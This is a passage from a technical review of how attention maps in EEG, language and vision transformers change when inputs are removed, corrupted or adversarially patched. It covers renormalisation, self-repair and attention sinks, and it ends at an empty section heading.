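When the primary region's signals were replaced with noise, relevance, an attribution measure, shifted towards neighbouring motor electrodes. The paper shows no attention maps for this condition, so this does not establish that any model's attention moved to those electrodes.

This result needs careful interpretation even as a finding about attribution, because of how the maps are scaled. Širca and colleagues divided each trial's map by a value close to its own maximum. Suppose the primary region, a neighbour and a distant electrode have relevances of 8, 4 and 1. Dividing by the maximum gives 1, 0.5 and 0.125. If noise reduces the primary region's relevance to 2 and nothing else changes, the scaled values become 0.5, 1 and 0.25. The neighbour now seems twice as relevant and is the brightest point on the map, though its relevance is still 4. Comparing the unscaled values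 would show whether the neighbours' relevance increased.

Another problem is that the maps include only trials the model classified correctly and with high confidence. If motor signals spread further in some people than in others, the trials that still qualify when the primary region is noisy may be those in which the neighbouring electrodes were already informative. The average map would then shift even if the model treated every trial as before. Širca and colleagues also did not measure accuracy under noise substitution, so the number of trials the model still classified correctly is unknown.

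Selecting correct trials is even less informative when accuracy is close to chance. With white noise at −5 dB on all channels, NeuroRVQ's accuracy on the four-class movement task fell from 68.9% to 25.9%. If a model either recognises a movement or guesses, about 95% of its correct answers at that level are lucky guesses. Širca and colleagues caution that a plausible map does not make a prediction trustworthy, and that attribution shows sensitivity and only region dropout tests reliance directly.

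### Attention maps of REVE and NeuroRVQ

Širca and colleagues extracted attention weights from the two models with the highest accuracy on clean data, REVE (22 layers) and NeuroRVQ (12 layers). To see what fine-tuning had changed, they compared each fine-tuned model's attention maps with those of its pre-trained version. The maps were nearly identical in the early layers. On the movement task, REVE's maps differed consistently from layer 16 onwards, where the fine-tuned model's attention was concentrated on the motor region. NeuroRVQ's maps differed from about layer 5. Its attention was concentrated on the motor region in the middle layers, then shifted to the back of the head in the later layers.

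Removing the motor region lowered NeuroRVQ's performance by 16.3 points, while removing the control region, which for this task includes the middle of the back of the head, did not lower it. An attention map of only those later layers could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that NeuroRVQ recognises movements from the visual areas. By the later layers, the tokens at the back of the head may hold information that originally came from other electrodes.

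The later layers may also matter less for the task. In a separate experiment, Širca and colleagues cut the models off at different layers, attached a new classifier and fine-tuned what remained. Layers after the sixth added little to NeuroRVQ's performance, and layers after the fourteenth added little to REVE's. This is a reason to give attention shifts in the last layers less weight than shifts in the middle layers. It does not prove that the full models do not use their last layers, because the shortened models were newly trained.

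Under white noise on all channels, REVE's attention changed progressively and was nearly uniform across the scalp at −5 dB. NeuroRVQ's attention was more stable, and at 0 dB its middle layers still resembled those on clean data. Removing tokens causes attention to be renormalised over the rest, but that cannot explain REVE's change because no token was missing. However, averaging over trials can make an attention map more uniform, so REVE's attention may still have been concentrated on a different electrode in each trial.

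The two versions of the paper differ on the effect of adding noise to one region. The October version reports that both models' attention stayed close to what it was on clean input. The May version reports the same for NeuroRVQ, but says that REVE appeared to redistribute its attention much as it did when a region was zero-padded. In most layers, this attention appeared to shift towards the electrodes surrounding the affected ones. The exception was the eyes task, where REVE attended to the perturbed region itself.

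In the May version, zero-padding a region also changed NeuroRVQ's attention, mostly in the late layers. On the eyes task, the change began at layer 8. On the imagined movement task, attention in the later layers shifted to regions away from the motor areas.

The May version describes these shifts from coloured maps of the scalp, without measuring the distance between maps or subtracting the shift that renormalisation alone would produce. Readers could disagree about whether a map is "close to clean". A move of REVE's attention to neighbouring electrodes under region noise is therefore not an established result, and the move under zero-padding is a visual impression that still needs to be measured.

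### Accuracy and attention under the same noise

With white noise on all channels at −5 dB, REVE's attention lost its pattern while NeuroRVQ's largely kept it. If the stability of attention indicated how well a model copes, NeuroRVQ should have lost less accuracy:

| Points lost at −5 dB | Movement | Imagined movement | Visual target | Eyes open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVE | 39.6 | 24.4 | 23.0 | 14.5 |
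| NeuroRVQ | 43.0 | 21.3 | 29.5 | 6.3 |

NeuroRVQ lost more than REVE on two of the four tasks and less on the other two. Over the seven datasets of the May version, the average losses were almost the same, at 19.8 points for REVE and 19.5 for NeuroRVQ. A network can give the usual weight to the usual electrodes and still fail, because the values it receives from them are now mostly noise. The comparison is limited because the two models differ in many other ways, and because both were so close to chance on the movement task that neither could have lost much more.

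Noise on the primary region alone also seems to lower accuracy without changing attention much. At −3 dB, it lowered accuracy on the movement task by 15.3 points for REVE and 20.8 for NeuroRVQ. NeuroRVQ also lost 18.2 points on the eyes task, more than twice what it lost when the same region was set to zero. According to the October version, both models' attention stayed close to what it was on clean recordings. However, the attention maps come from recordings with region noise at 5 dB. The −3 dB noise had 6.3 times as much power, so attention might have changed visibly at that level.

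Weak noise can still lower accuracy substantially. LaBraM's accuracy fell by 27.5 points at about 6 dB on the clinical data, but that is a different model on a different task, and Wang and colleagues measured only accuracy. To find out whether region noise lowers accuracy without shifting attention, researchers would have to measure both on the same trials at the same noise level.

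## Why attention may move to the neighbours of a removed input

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Širca and colleagues described REVE's attention as shifting towards the electrodes around a silenced region. Measuring this shift would not explain it, because the surrounding electrodes might record the same brain activity, they might have had the most attention to begin with, or the model might give more attention to electrodes that lie close together. REVE would be using them as substitutes only if they also carried the lost information.

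### Three meanings of "neighbour"

Neighbours are usually inputs close in space or sequence, such as adjacent electrodes, adjoining image patches or consecutive words. Inputs can also be neighbours because they carry similar information or because the same token already attends strongly to both.

In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the two occurrences of "Mary" are similar in content but seven words apart. The first is next to "and", which has a quite different meaning. An attention sink is a neighbour in attention of every input that receives much attention, though it may be far from those inputs and have nothing in common with them.

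On the scalp, the three meanings tend to coincide. Adjacent electrodes record overlapping sources, and a model fine-tuned on movements may attend to all the central electrodes. Relevance shifted to neighbouring motor electrodes after noise substitution, which is consistent with all three meanings.

To separate these explanations, researchers can record three measures for every remaining electrode: its distance from the removed one, the correlation between the two signals on clean trials, and its attention weight before the removal. A regression then shows which measure best predicts how much more attention the electrode gains than renormalisation alone would give it. The most informative electrodes are those for which the three measures predict different gains. For example, C3 and C4 lie over the hand areas on opposite sides of the head, so a model may attend strongly to both although they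 are far apart.

### A preference for nearby positions

Renormalisation can move attention to the removed electrode's spatial neighbours if the model also attends more to nearby positions. Renormalisation alone does not depend on distance.

*HEAR* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) presents an EEG model that can learn such a preference directly. A small network turns the difference between two electrodes' coordinates into one number per head, and the model adds that number to the attention score.

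Suppose six electrodes, A to F, form a ring around the head. Each gives 0.34 of its attention to itself, 0.30 to each of the two beside it and 0.02 to each of the other three. Without A, B and F have 0.30 of their attention to reassign, while C, D and E have only 0.02. The table shows the attention each electrode receives from the five that remain:

| | B and F (beside A) | C and E | D (opposite A) |
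|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| After removal | 0.86 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Increase | 23% | 15% | 4% |

The increase gets smaller with distance from A, although no score has changed. B and F had attended most to A, and they reassign most of that attention to themselves and to C and E. Applying the renormalisation formula to each row before adding up gives exactly the values in the table. Applying it to the column totals instead would give 15% everywhere, and the larger increases at B and F would then wrongly suggest that they had taken over from A. In the first layer, a preference for nearby positions can't explain any excess over the row-by-row values.

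In deeper layers the scores change too, so a different test is needed. If the model takes coordinates as input, researchers can swap the coordinates of a nearby and a distant electrode without swapping their signals. The excess attention suggests a preference for position if it follows the coordinates, and for content if it follows the signal.

Such a preference may matter little for accuracy. Chen and colleagues did not test the effect of removing only the coordinate-based scores from their model. But when they removed these scores from a version that already lacked another attention step, balanced accuracy changed by less than 3 points on each of five datasets.

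### Similar signals and similar keys

Electrodes that record the same source produce similar tokens, which tend to have similar keys, apart from the effect of their position vectors. In the first layer, similar keys simply give two tokens similar weights, both before and after the removal. From the second layer on, the query can change as well. If the keys stay the same, the change in token *j*'s score is

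$$d_j = \frac{\Delta q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Δ*q* is the change in the query and *n* is the number of entries in a key. Tokens with similar keys therefore gain or lose together. If the new query matches motor activity more closely than the old one, every token whose key indicates motor activity gains, wherever its electrode is.

A similar key does not guarantee similar information, because the model computes keys and values with different matrices. To test whether similar keys are enough to cause the shift, one can look for electrodes whose keys resemble the removed electrode's but whose signals do not correlate with its signal. If these electrodes gain as much attention as those with correlated signals, the shift does not depend on shared information.

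A more direct test of shared signals is to copy the removed electrode's signal to a distant electrode and give the adjacent one an unrelated signal. If attention moves because of content, it should go to the distant copy. (The resulting recording is unlike any real one, so the same copying should also be run with a control electrode's signal.)

There is good evidence that EEG electrodes overlap in what they record. Širca and colleagues cite an experiment in which BrainOmni's developers replaced the model's channel compression with attention between individual electrodes. Accuracy fell on every dataset. The developers think this is because compression removes redundant information between adjacent electrodes.

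In *Representational and Functional Robustness to Electrode Montages in EEG Foundation Models* (2026), Steglich, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the outputs of four frozen EEG models. The two tasks were to tell open eyes from closed, using up to 128 electrodes, and imagined left-hand movements from right-hand ones, using up to 62. Classifiers trained and tested on a reduced set of electrodes did about as well as those with the full set, so the remaining electrodes still held most of the useful information.

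A model may still fail to find that information when electrodes go missing. When Steglich and colleagues trained a classifier on all the electrodes and tested it on fewer, the result depended on how they summarised REVE's output. Averaging the tokens within ten scalp regions led to small losses in performance. A learned query that attended to all the remaining tokens led to the largest losses of any setting, although the underlying network was the same. Steglich and colleagues caution that regional averages are stable by construction, so the comparison reflects the two summaries more than REVE itself.

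They also found that a model's internal vectors can change a great deal with little loss of performance, as in CBraMod, or stay similar while performance falls, as in LUNA, which compresses its channels into a few learned tokens. The size of the change inside a network is therefore weak evidence of whether the network compensated.

### Training a model to turn away from bad electrodes

Compensation is easiest to identify in a system trained for it. In *Robust learning from corrupted EEG with dynamic spatial filtering*, Banville, Wood and colleagues (2021) placed a small attention network in front of a convolutional classifier. For each stretch of recording, the attention network computes weights for mixing the channels into new ones, based on how strongly each channel varies or how the channels vary together. During training, they corrupted each channel with a probability of one half, either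 blending white noise into the signal or replacing the signal with it.

The tests used 2,993 hospital recordings labelled normal or abnormal, 994 nights of recordings from a sleep clinic, and 98 recordings that people made at home with a four-electrode headband. With the strongest noise on the hospital data, the method's accuracy was 29.4 points higher than that of a plain network trained without corruption. Most of this gain came from training on corrupted data, since the attention network added only 1.8 to 7.5 points over a plain network trained the same way. On the 17 noisiest home recordings, the method's median balanced accuracy was 65.0%, against 58.4% for the plain network trained without corruption. The attention network was essential on these recordings, because training the plain network on corrupted data made it worse on average.

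For the hospital recordings, the model used six electrodes: Fp1 and Fp2 on the forehead, T3 and T4 on the left and right sides of the head, and Fz and Cz along the midline. T3 and T4 had the most weight when no noise was added. When Banville and colleagues replaced T3 with white noise, its weight fell and other channels gained weight, including a slight gain at T4, the electrode farthest from T3. When they replaced both T3 and T4, the weight moved mostly to Fp1 and Fp2. Some of the mixtures had measured a difference between the two sides of the head, and they still did, using Fp1 or Fp2 instead of the noisy electrode.

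Renormalisation cannot explain this shift, because these weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. A preference for nearby positions cannot explain the rise at T4 either, because T4 is far from T3. T4 was T3's neighbour in attention, and it was also useful for the task. This shows that a network can be trained to move weight to a distant electrode that still works, but not that a transformer trained on clean recordings does the same.

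*An Interpretable and Attention-based Method for Gaze Estimation Using Electroencephalography* (Weng, Plomecka and colleagues, 2023) gives another example in which the weight went somewhere other than the spatial neighbours. Its networks use signals from 128 electrodes to estimate where on a screen a person is looking. In one recording, the electrodes around both ears had abnormally large signals. According to relevance propagation, a plain convolutional network still relied heavily on electrodes near the left ear, and it missed the true position by 265.18 pixels. A version with attention gave little weight to the ears and more to the front of the head, which is close to the eyes, and missed by 64.33 pixels.

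That recording is far from typical. Over the whole test, this version of the network reduced the average error only from 115.0 to 112.4 pixels. The comparison also uses two separately trained networks, so it does not show one network's attention moving when noise appears. Better evidence comes from a related task on the direction of eye movements. In recordings with at least one noisy electrode, 42% of the noisy electrodes had a normalised weight below 0.05, compared with 19% of the others. These weights, too, come from a function that does not force them to sum to 1.

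A transformer may learn to compensate for missing inputs if some are missing during training. One can test this by training two copies on the same data, one with random electrodes missing and one without. If the explanation is right, the copy trained with electrodes missing should show a larger excess of attention on the neighbours of a removed electrode and lose less accuracy. Comparing REVE, which was trained with electrodes missing, with LaBraM or NeuroRVQ can't replace this experiment because the models differ in many other ways.

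The copy without practice may compensate too. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only undamaged sequences. The models still answered correctly half the time when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. Further training on moderately corrupted sequences raised this tolerance to 90% without a measurable loss on clean ones.

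Garg and Beck also traced where the recovery takes place. They ran the damaged sequence, reset the network's internal values to those of the clean run one position at a time, and measured how much each reset changed the score of the right answer. In the first layer of a ten-layer model, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an intact one, and the effect fell sharply with distance after the nearest corrupted number. By the fourth or fifth layer, the intact positions mattered more. The position that produces the answer eventually had 17 times the effect of the other intact positions. They found the same movement from corrupted to intact positions in pretrained language models. They did not measure attention weights, but their results suggest that closeness to the damage matters mainly in early layers, so a shift towards spatial neighbours in a late layer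 needs a different explanation.

### Removing the neighbour as well

Suppose two electrodes, E and F, carry the same signal, and a model uses it to choose between two equally common answers:

| Removed | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | – |
| E | 80% | 0 |
| F | 80% | 0 |
| E and F | 50% | 30 |

Removing one electrode at a time suggests that the model relies on neither, yet without both it can only guess. The single tests miss the reliance because each leaves a complete copy of the signal in place. A simple measure of this is the interaction, the loss from removing both minus the two separate losses:

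$$I = L_{EF} - L_E - L_F$$

Here the interaction is 30. An interaction of 0 means the losses add up. A negative value can mean the model needs both inputs together. If it used only the difference between E and F, for example, removing either might lower accuracy by 30 points and removing both would still lower it by 30, so the interaction would be −30. Accuracy that is already close to chance also produces negative values, because it cannot fall much further. Measuring the change in the model's output score helps avoid that problem.

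The three-electrode model shows why this test is needed alongside an attention map. When B is removed, most of its attention moves to A, but removing A as well does not lower accuracy. Removing B and C together lowers accuracy to 50%. Removing C alone lowers it by 25 points, and removing B alone does not lower it. The interaction between B and C is therefore 25 points, which identifies C as B's substitute.

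Sixty-four electrodes form 2,016 pairs, and testing only pairs misses any signal that three electrodes share. Researchers can use excess attention or correlated signals to choose which groups to test, with matched groups as controls. With few electrodes, they can test every combination. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026) does this for a dataset with only C3, Cz and C4, using each electrode alone, each pair and all three.

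Removing a whole region takes out many possible substitutes at once, but a larger loss than from removing scattered electrodes does not prove that the region's electrodes were redundant. On the movement task of Širca and colleagues, LaBraM lost 23.9 points without the motor region but only 9.0 without the randomly drawn electrodes. The random draw included only nine of the motor region's up to 23 electrodes and left C3 and C4 in place. LaBraM therefore lost about one point per missing motor electrode in both tests, as it would if the losses simply added up. NeuroRVQ lost slightly more without the randomly drawn electrodes than without the motor region. Testing for redundancy would require removing parts of the motor region separately and then together.

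### Self-repair in language models

A substitute may also be a part of the network instead of another input. When researchers disable attention heads in language models, later parts of the network often change their output and compensate for some of what was lost, which is called self-repair. In the example of E and F, the second copy of the signal was already present, whereas in self-repair a later part changes in response to the damage.

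*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the final score of the correct next token, with how much that score falls when the head is disabled. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for the other 0.3.

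They applied this to the language model Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text, replacing the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text. For many heads, especially in later layers, the score fell by less than the direct effect. The repair was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

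Part of self-repair is arithmetic, much like renormalisation in an attention map. Before producing its scores, the model divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's size. Disabling a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the division enlarges everything that is left. If the correct token's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and the enlargement is 2%, disabling the head changes the score to (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79. The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other part of the network has reacted. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair.

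The rest does involve other parts of the network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with that layer's outputs on 15 other prompts. In their examples, the contribution of a later attention layer, layer 20, rose substantially, while the contributions of most other attention layers hardly changed. The model had been trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so the compensation did not come from dropout.

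In GPT-2-small, some of the repair happens through attention. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identifies a group of heads that copy the right name to the output, and backup heads that do this only when researchers disable the first group. It also describes negative heads, which lower the right name's score. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that after researchers disable the three main copying heads, two negative heads account for 39% of the repair.

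The backup heads and the negative heads help restore the answer through opposite changes in attention. When the copying heads are removed, the backup heads attend more to the name and raise its score, while the negative heads attend less to it and so lower its score less. An attention map averaged over all these heads could therefore show little change at the name.

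## When attention changes without tracking useful information

Experiments on images suggest that vision transformers sometimes move attention away from inputs damaged by ordinary noise and blur and towards informative ones. But an input can also gain attention because someone designed it to mislead the model, and attention sinks can hold most of the attention in a trained model while adding very little to its output.

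### Damaged patches and adversarial patches

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared a small vision transformer, DeiT-small, with the convolutional network ResNet-50. They trained both the same way, because differences in training can change robustness as much as differences in architecture. They then perturbed some of the 196 patches in each image, using either natural corruption (15 types, such as noise and blur, at their highest strength) or an adversarial patch, with pixels optimised to make the model answer wrongly. The fooling rate is the share of images that a model gets wrong after the perturbation, out of those both models had classified correctly.

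| Perturbed patches | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 96 corrupted | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| 160 corrupted | 22.1% | 43.4% |
| All 196 corrupted | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| 1 adversarial | 61.5% | 30.6% |
| 2 adversarial | 95.4% | 59.3% |
| 4 adversarial | 100% | 87.2% |

When nearly half of the image was corrupted, the transformer made fewer than half as many errors as the ResNet. But a single adversarial patch covering about 0.5% of the image fooled the transformer twice as often as the ResNet.

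Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. In their attention rollouts, the transformer attends less to corrupted patches that cover the main object, and keeps its attention on the object when the corrupted patches are in the background. Their evidence consists of example images, with no measurement over the test set, and the model correctly classified the corrupted images in the paper's opening figure. The images therefore can't show whether attention also shifted away from the corrupted patches when the model failed.

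One measurement of adversarial patches used gradients instead of attention. A single patch accounted for 1.98% of the total gradient in DeiT-small and 0.42% in ResNet-50. The DeiT-small figure is about four times the patch's share of the image's area.

Changing the attention gives better evidence that it was responsible. Gu and colleagues divided all the scores by a constant *T* greater than 1 before softmax, which makes the weights more even. If 195 patches have a score of 0 and one has a score of about 7.5, that one receives 90% of the attention. With *T* = 2, it receives only 18%. This smoothing made the transformers harder to fool and hardly reduced their accuracy on clean images. MLP-Mixer, a network that also cuts images into patches but has no attention, had a fooling rate of about 31%, close to ResNet-50's.

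Similarly, *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that in the robot-control model OpenVLA, a patch of random noise left attention largely stable, while an adversarial patch drew it away from the relevant objects.

A rise in attention on a perturbed input does not therefore prove that the input still holds useful information. In the EEG task with open and closed eyes, REVE attended to the perturbed region itself. The region might have kept some usable signal, or the perturbation might have produced keys that happened to match the queries. Measuring accuracy with the region removed would help distinguish these explanations. A fall in attention is easier to interpret if accuracy holds up, because the model has then probably ignored the damage. This also needs checking on the trials the model gets wrong.

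### Attention fixed on a few fragile tokens

That experiment left part of the image intact unless all 196 patches were corrupted. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, corrupted whole images and found much less stable attention. In FAN, a vision transformer designed for robustness, nearly all the tokens in a layer attended to the same few tokens, a pattern they call token overfocusing. When they added Gaussian noise to the image, attention moved to an entirely different set of tokens.

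To test this beyond single images, they computed the cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted attention maps for images across ImageNet, using every layer and keeping the heads separate. The similarities were very low for the original model, though the paper shows only their distributions and gives no average. Cosine similarity is good at detecting changes in the most-attended tokens but reveals little about the rest of the map.

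Guo and colleagues then trained models for steadier attention in two ways. One mixes each token with its neighbours before attention, over an area that the network chooses for each token. The other penalises the network during training when different tokens attend to the same places. Clean accuracy is in percent, and the corruption error averages over 15 types of damage, with lower values being better:

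| | Clean accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Original FAN | 83.9 | 46.1 |
| With mixing of neighbours | 84.3 | 44.9 |
| With the penalty | 84.0 | 44.4 |
| With both | 84.3 | 43.7 |

Both changes also raised the similarity between attention maps for clean and corrupted images, but the fact that attention became steadier as accuracy improved does not show that one caused the other. Averaging neighbouring patches cancels some of the noise before attention begins, which could improve accuracy by itself. The combined method helped most on noise, while its error on elastic distortion rose slightly, from 61.6 to 62.1.

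The similarity score also doesn't measure whether noise corrupts the values a head passes on. The penalty led many tokens to attend mainly to themselves. If every token in a head attended only to itself, the head's attention map would never change, so its similarity would be 1 under any noise, even if every value were corrupted. NeuroRVQ's attention to EEG electrodes was stable under noise while its accuracy collapsed, and high similarity in an image model isn't reassuring without an accuracy measurement either.

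### Noise and conflicting sources in vision-language models

With a vision-language model, one can perturb the object a question is about and measure how much the model attends to it when answering. Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, asked several models to name the object in a marked box. They added noise to the object, its surroundings or the whole image. For one model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, they calculated the ratio of attention on the object to attention on its surroundings, which averaged about 0.19 without noise.

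Adding noise to the surroundings raised the ratio, and more noise raised it further. Merlo and colleagues describe this as a reallocation of focus to the intact object. It may be, but the ratio would also rise if the object's score stayed the same and the scores of the surroundings fell. If noise lowered each of those scores by 0.69, their exponentials would halve and the ratio would double to 0.38.

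In trials the model answered correctly, moderate noise on the object also increased attention to it in the middle layers. Severe noise reduced that attention. Merlo and colleagues suggest that the model compensates for partial damage by attending more to the object. Selection could produce the same pattern. Across all the models they tested, moderate noise on the object reduced accuracy from about 80% to 50% for unaltered photographs, and nearly to zero for most images in which another object had replaced the original. Correct answers went with more attention to the object even without noise, so the images still answered correctly under noise may be those whose objects had attracted more attention from the start. Comparing each noisy image with its own clean version would distinguish between these explanations.

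Another of their results fits poorly with compensation. When the object was noisy, the model's correct answers were closer in meaning to the scene's label (a laptop in an office, for example) than when the object was clean. This suggests that the model relied more on the surroundings to infer the object, in the same trials where its attention to the object rose.

Attention can also move towards the better source while the answer still comes from the worse one. In *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), models answered questions about an image with the help of retrieved documents, some of them misleading. Three of the four models whose attention the paper compares gave the image a slightly larger share of attention when the document was misleading. The average shift was no more than 0.013 in any model and was concentrated in the last third of the layers. Yet when the models answered wrongly, they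 had almost always copied a claim from a document. Among cases where the image and document conflicted, a low share for the image was associated with following the text, so attention still carried some information about the answer. The paper draws no causal conclusion from the attention results.

### Why softmax encourages attention sinks

The tokens that FAN overfocused on may have mattered less than their weights suggest. Guo and colleagues did not measure the values of these tokens, so some of them may have been attention sinks.

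Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. This is least disruptive when the weight goes to a token whose key matches most queries and whose value is close to zero. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this as a widely discussed explanation for attention sinks.

Suppose a head has a sink with a score of 6 and 100 other tokens with scores of 0. The sink gets 80% of the attention. If one of the other tokens becomes relevant and its score rises to 9, that token gets 94% and the sink drops to 5%, although the sink's own score is still 6. If a perturbation then returns the token's score to 0, the sink's share goes back up to 80%. The head is no longer collecting useful information, but a map of the change in attention looks as if the sink had replaced the token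 as a source of it.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a real head of this kind in the first layer of the language model Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to a special token at the start of the text. In the paper's example, the special token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest. In a typical prompt to the larger Llama 3.1 405B, nearly 80% of attention goes to the first token.

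The first token is a natural choice in such models because every later token can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that attention never updates this token with information from the rest of the text, since it cannot attend to later tokens. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), its key vector is unusually short but still produces high attention scores because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

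In models where tokens can attend in both directions, other tokens become sinks. These are mainly separators and punctuation in BERT, and background patches with little content in vision transformers. An EEG model could conceivably use a quiet electrode as a sink, and that electrode would then look important on a map of the scalp.

Some designers add a token with no input content to act as the sink. In vision transformers, these tokens are called registers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) adds one to diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in several passes, and reports consistent gains in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Without the added token, the sinks in these models shift position. Such a shift would make two attention maps differ greatly even if the content collected barely changed. A sink with a fixed position is easy to leave out of the comparison.

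### Multiplying the weight by the size of the value

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a measure that takes the values into account. For each token it gives the length of the vector that the token actually adds to the head's output:

$$\|\alpha_j f(x_j)\|,\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix, and the double bars stand for length. Take a head with only two tokens, a sink and a word:

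| | Attention weight | Length of *f*(*x*) | Weighted length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink, intact | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Word, intact | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Sink, perturbed | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Word, perturbed | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |

In the intact run, the sink receives nine times as much attention as the word but contributes less than a third as much. The perturbation shifts only a tenth of the attention, and the sink still receives most of the total, but the word's contribution doubles.

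Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Separators received very large attention weights but contributed little, because their vectors were shorter where their weights were larger. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also gave frequent words shorter vectors without giving them lower attention weights. In a German–English translation system, weighted lengths matched words with their translations more accurately than attention weights did.

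Perturbation studies can use weighted length to discount some attention shifts. If a token's weight changes a lot but its weighted length is tiny in both runs, the head's output hardly depends on what that token supplies. Each run needs its own value vectors for this calculation, because zero-padding and noise change the values as well as the weights.

### Removing the sink

Removing a sink can be very disruptive because the remaining attention weights are renormalised. In the two-token example, removing the sink from the intact input raises the word's weight from 0.10 to 1 and its contribution from 0.30 to 3. Setting the sink's value to zero while keeping its weight would change the output by only 0.09. Comparing the two tests separates the effect of the sink's content from its role in keeping the other weights low.

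Barbero and colleagues removed the first token from prompts to Gemma 7B, and the model's attention maps became much smoother. They also changed one word in a sentence, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the effect spread much further into the other tokens' vectors across the layers when the first token was missing. They conclude that attention sinks keep deep transformers from mixing their tokens too much. Part of the effect could also come from the unfamiliar input if the model had rarely seen text without its usual first token. Repeating the test on a model trained both with and without that token would help check this.

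A perturbation study should therefore keep attention sinks in place when it removes other inputs, and test the removal of sinks separately. Otherwise, a researcher who removes tokens one by one will find that the model depends heavily on an empty token, and may also see attention spread to unrelated inputs.

### Forcing attention onto the right part of an image

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a model does better when attention goes from a sink to the object in question, as it might if sinks waste attention. The benchmark consists of questions about small details in large photographs. A box marks each target and covers only 0.3% to 0.4% of the image tokens. The paper defines a visual sink as an image token outside the box that gets at least 100 times the attention it would get if all image tokens shared equally.

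Seven of the ten models Zhang and colleagues examined had strong visual sinks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four tokens per image received 66% of the attention within the image at the layer where sinks were strongest. Replacing the question with a generic prompt left the sinks almost unchanged. The sinks' keys pointed in the same direction as the key of the text sink, the text token that the question attends to most. When the researchers gave this key to eight random image tokens in four of the models, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image.

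The main experiment removed the part of each visual sink's key that pointed towards the text sink's key, and left the queries and values unchanged. In the same four models, the text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 0.10 to 0.21, while attention on the target stayed about the same. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the visual sinks had drawn their attention from the text sink. But the text sink already held 40% to 57% of the attention, so renormalisation alone would send it most of what was freed. The matching keys are therefore stronger evidence of a link.

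The edit changed the attention map a great deal. Before it, the most-attended image token was never inside the target box in these models, and afterwards it was there in 16% to 72% of images. This happened only because the tokens around the object that had drawn more attention no longer did, although someone comparing the two maps would think that attention had shifted to the object.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues took the sinks' attention at every layer of the language model and spread it over the other image tokens in proportion to the attention those tokens already had. They tried this both in all heads and in only the heads that gave the image more than half of their attention. Attention on the target rose up to 2.6-fold in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B. Accuracy stayed flat in both models, although the intervention changed between 3% and 11% of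 the answers.

This is good evidence that more attention on the right place need not improve an answer. It tests focus on the target less directly, because proportional sharing also raises the attention on every irrelevant patch. Where sinks hold 62% of the attention within the image, sharing it out multiplies the attention on each remaining patch by 1/0.38, or about 2.6, so the target stands out from the other patches no more than before. The larger rise in InternVL3.5-8B must have an additional cause, since its sinks held only 24% at their strongest layer. A more selective test would move the freed attention to the target alone and, in a control run, to an equally small patch elsewhere.

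The sinks in the four models were dispensable because their value vectors were small. They held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image, but their contribution was only 3% to 16% as long as the full attention output. Gemma-4 models had sinks that looked just as strong on an attention map, but their value vectors were of ordinary size. These sinks' contribution was at least as long as the full output, and editing their keys noticeably changed the models' predictions. In most Gemma-4 layers, a token can attend only to a limited stretch of the input before it, so the question tokens cannot reach the text sink, and image tokens act as sinks instead. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the images until the whole prompt fitted into this stretch, the image's share of attention in those layers fell from 51–60% to 14–19%.

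Text sinks are not always negligible either. In the four models without this restriction, the text sink's contribution was 38% to 66% as long as the full output, because even a short vector can contribute substantially when its weight is large enough. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites an analysis that found structured, global information in sinks. Whether a sink is empty therefore needs to be measured in each model.

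### Where value size misleads

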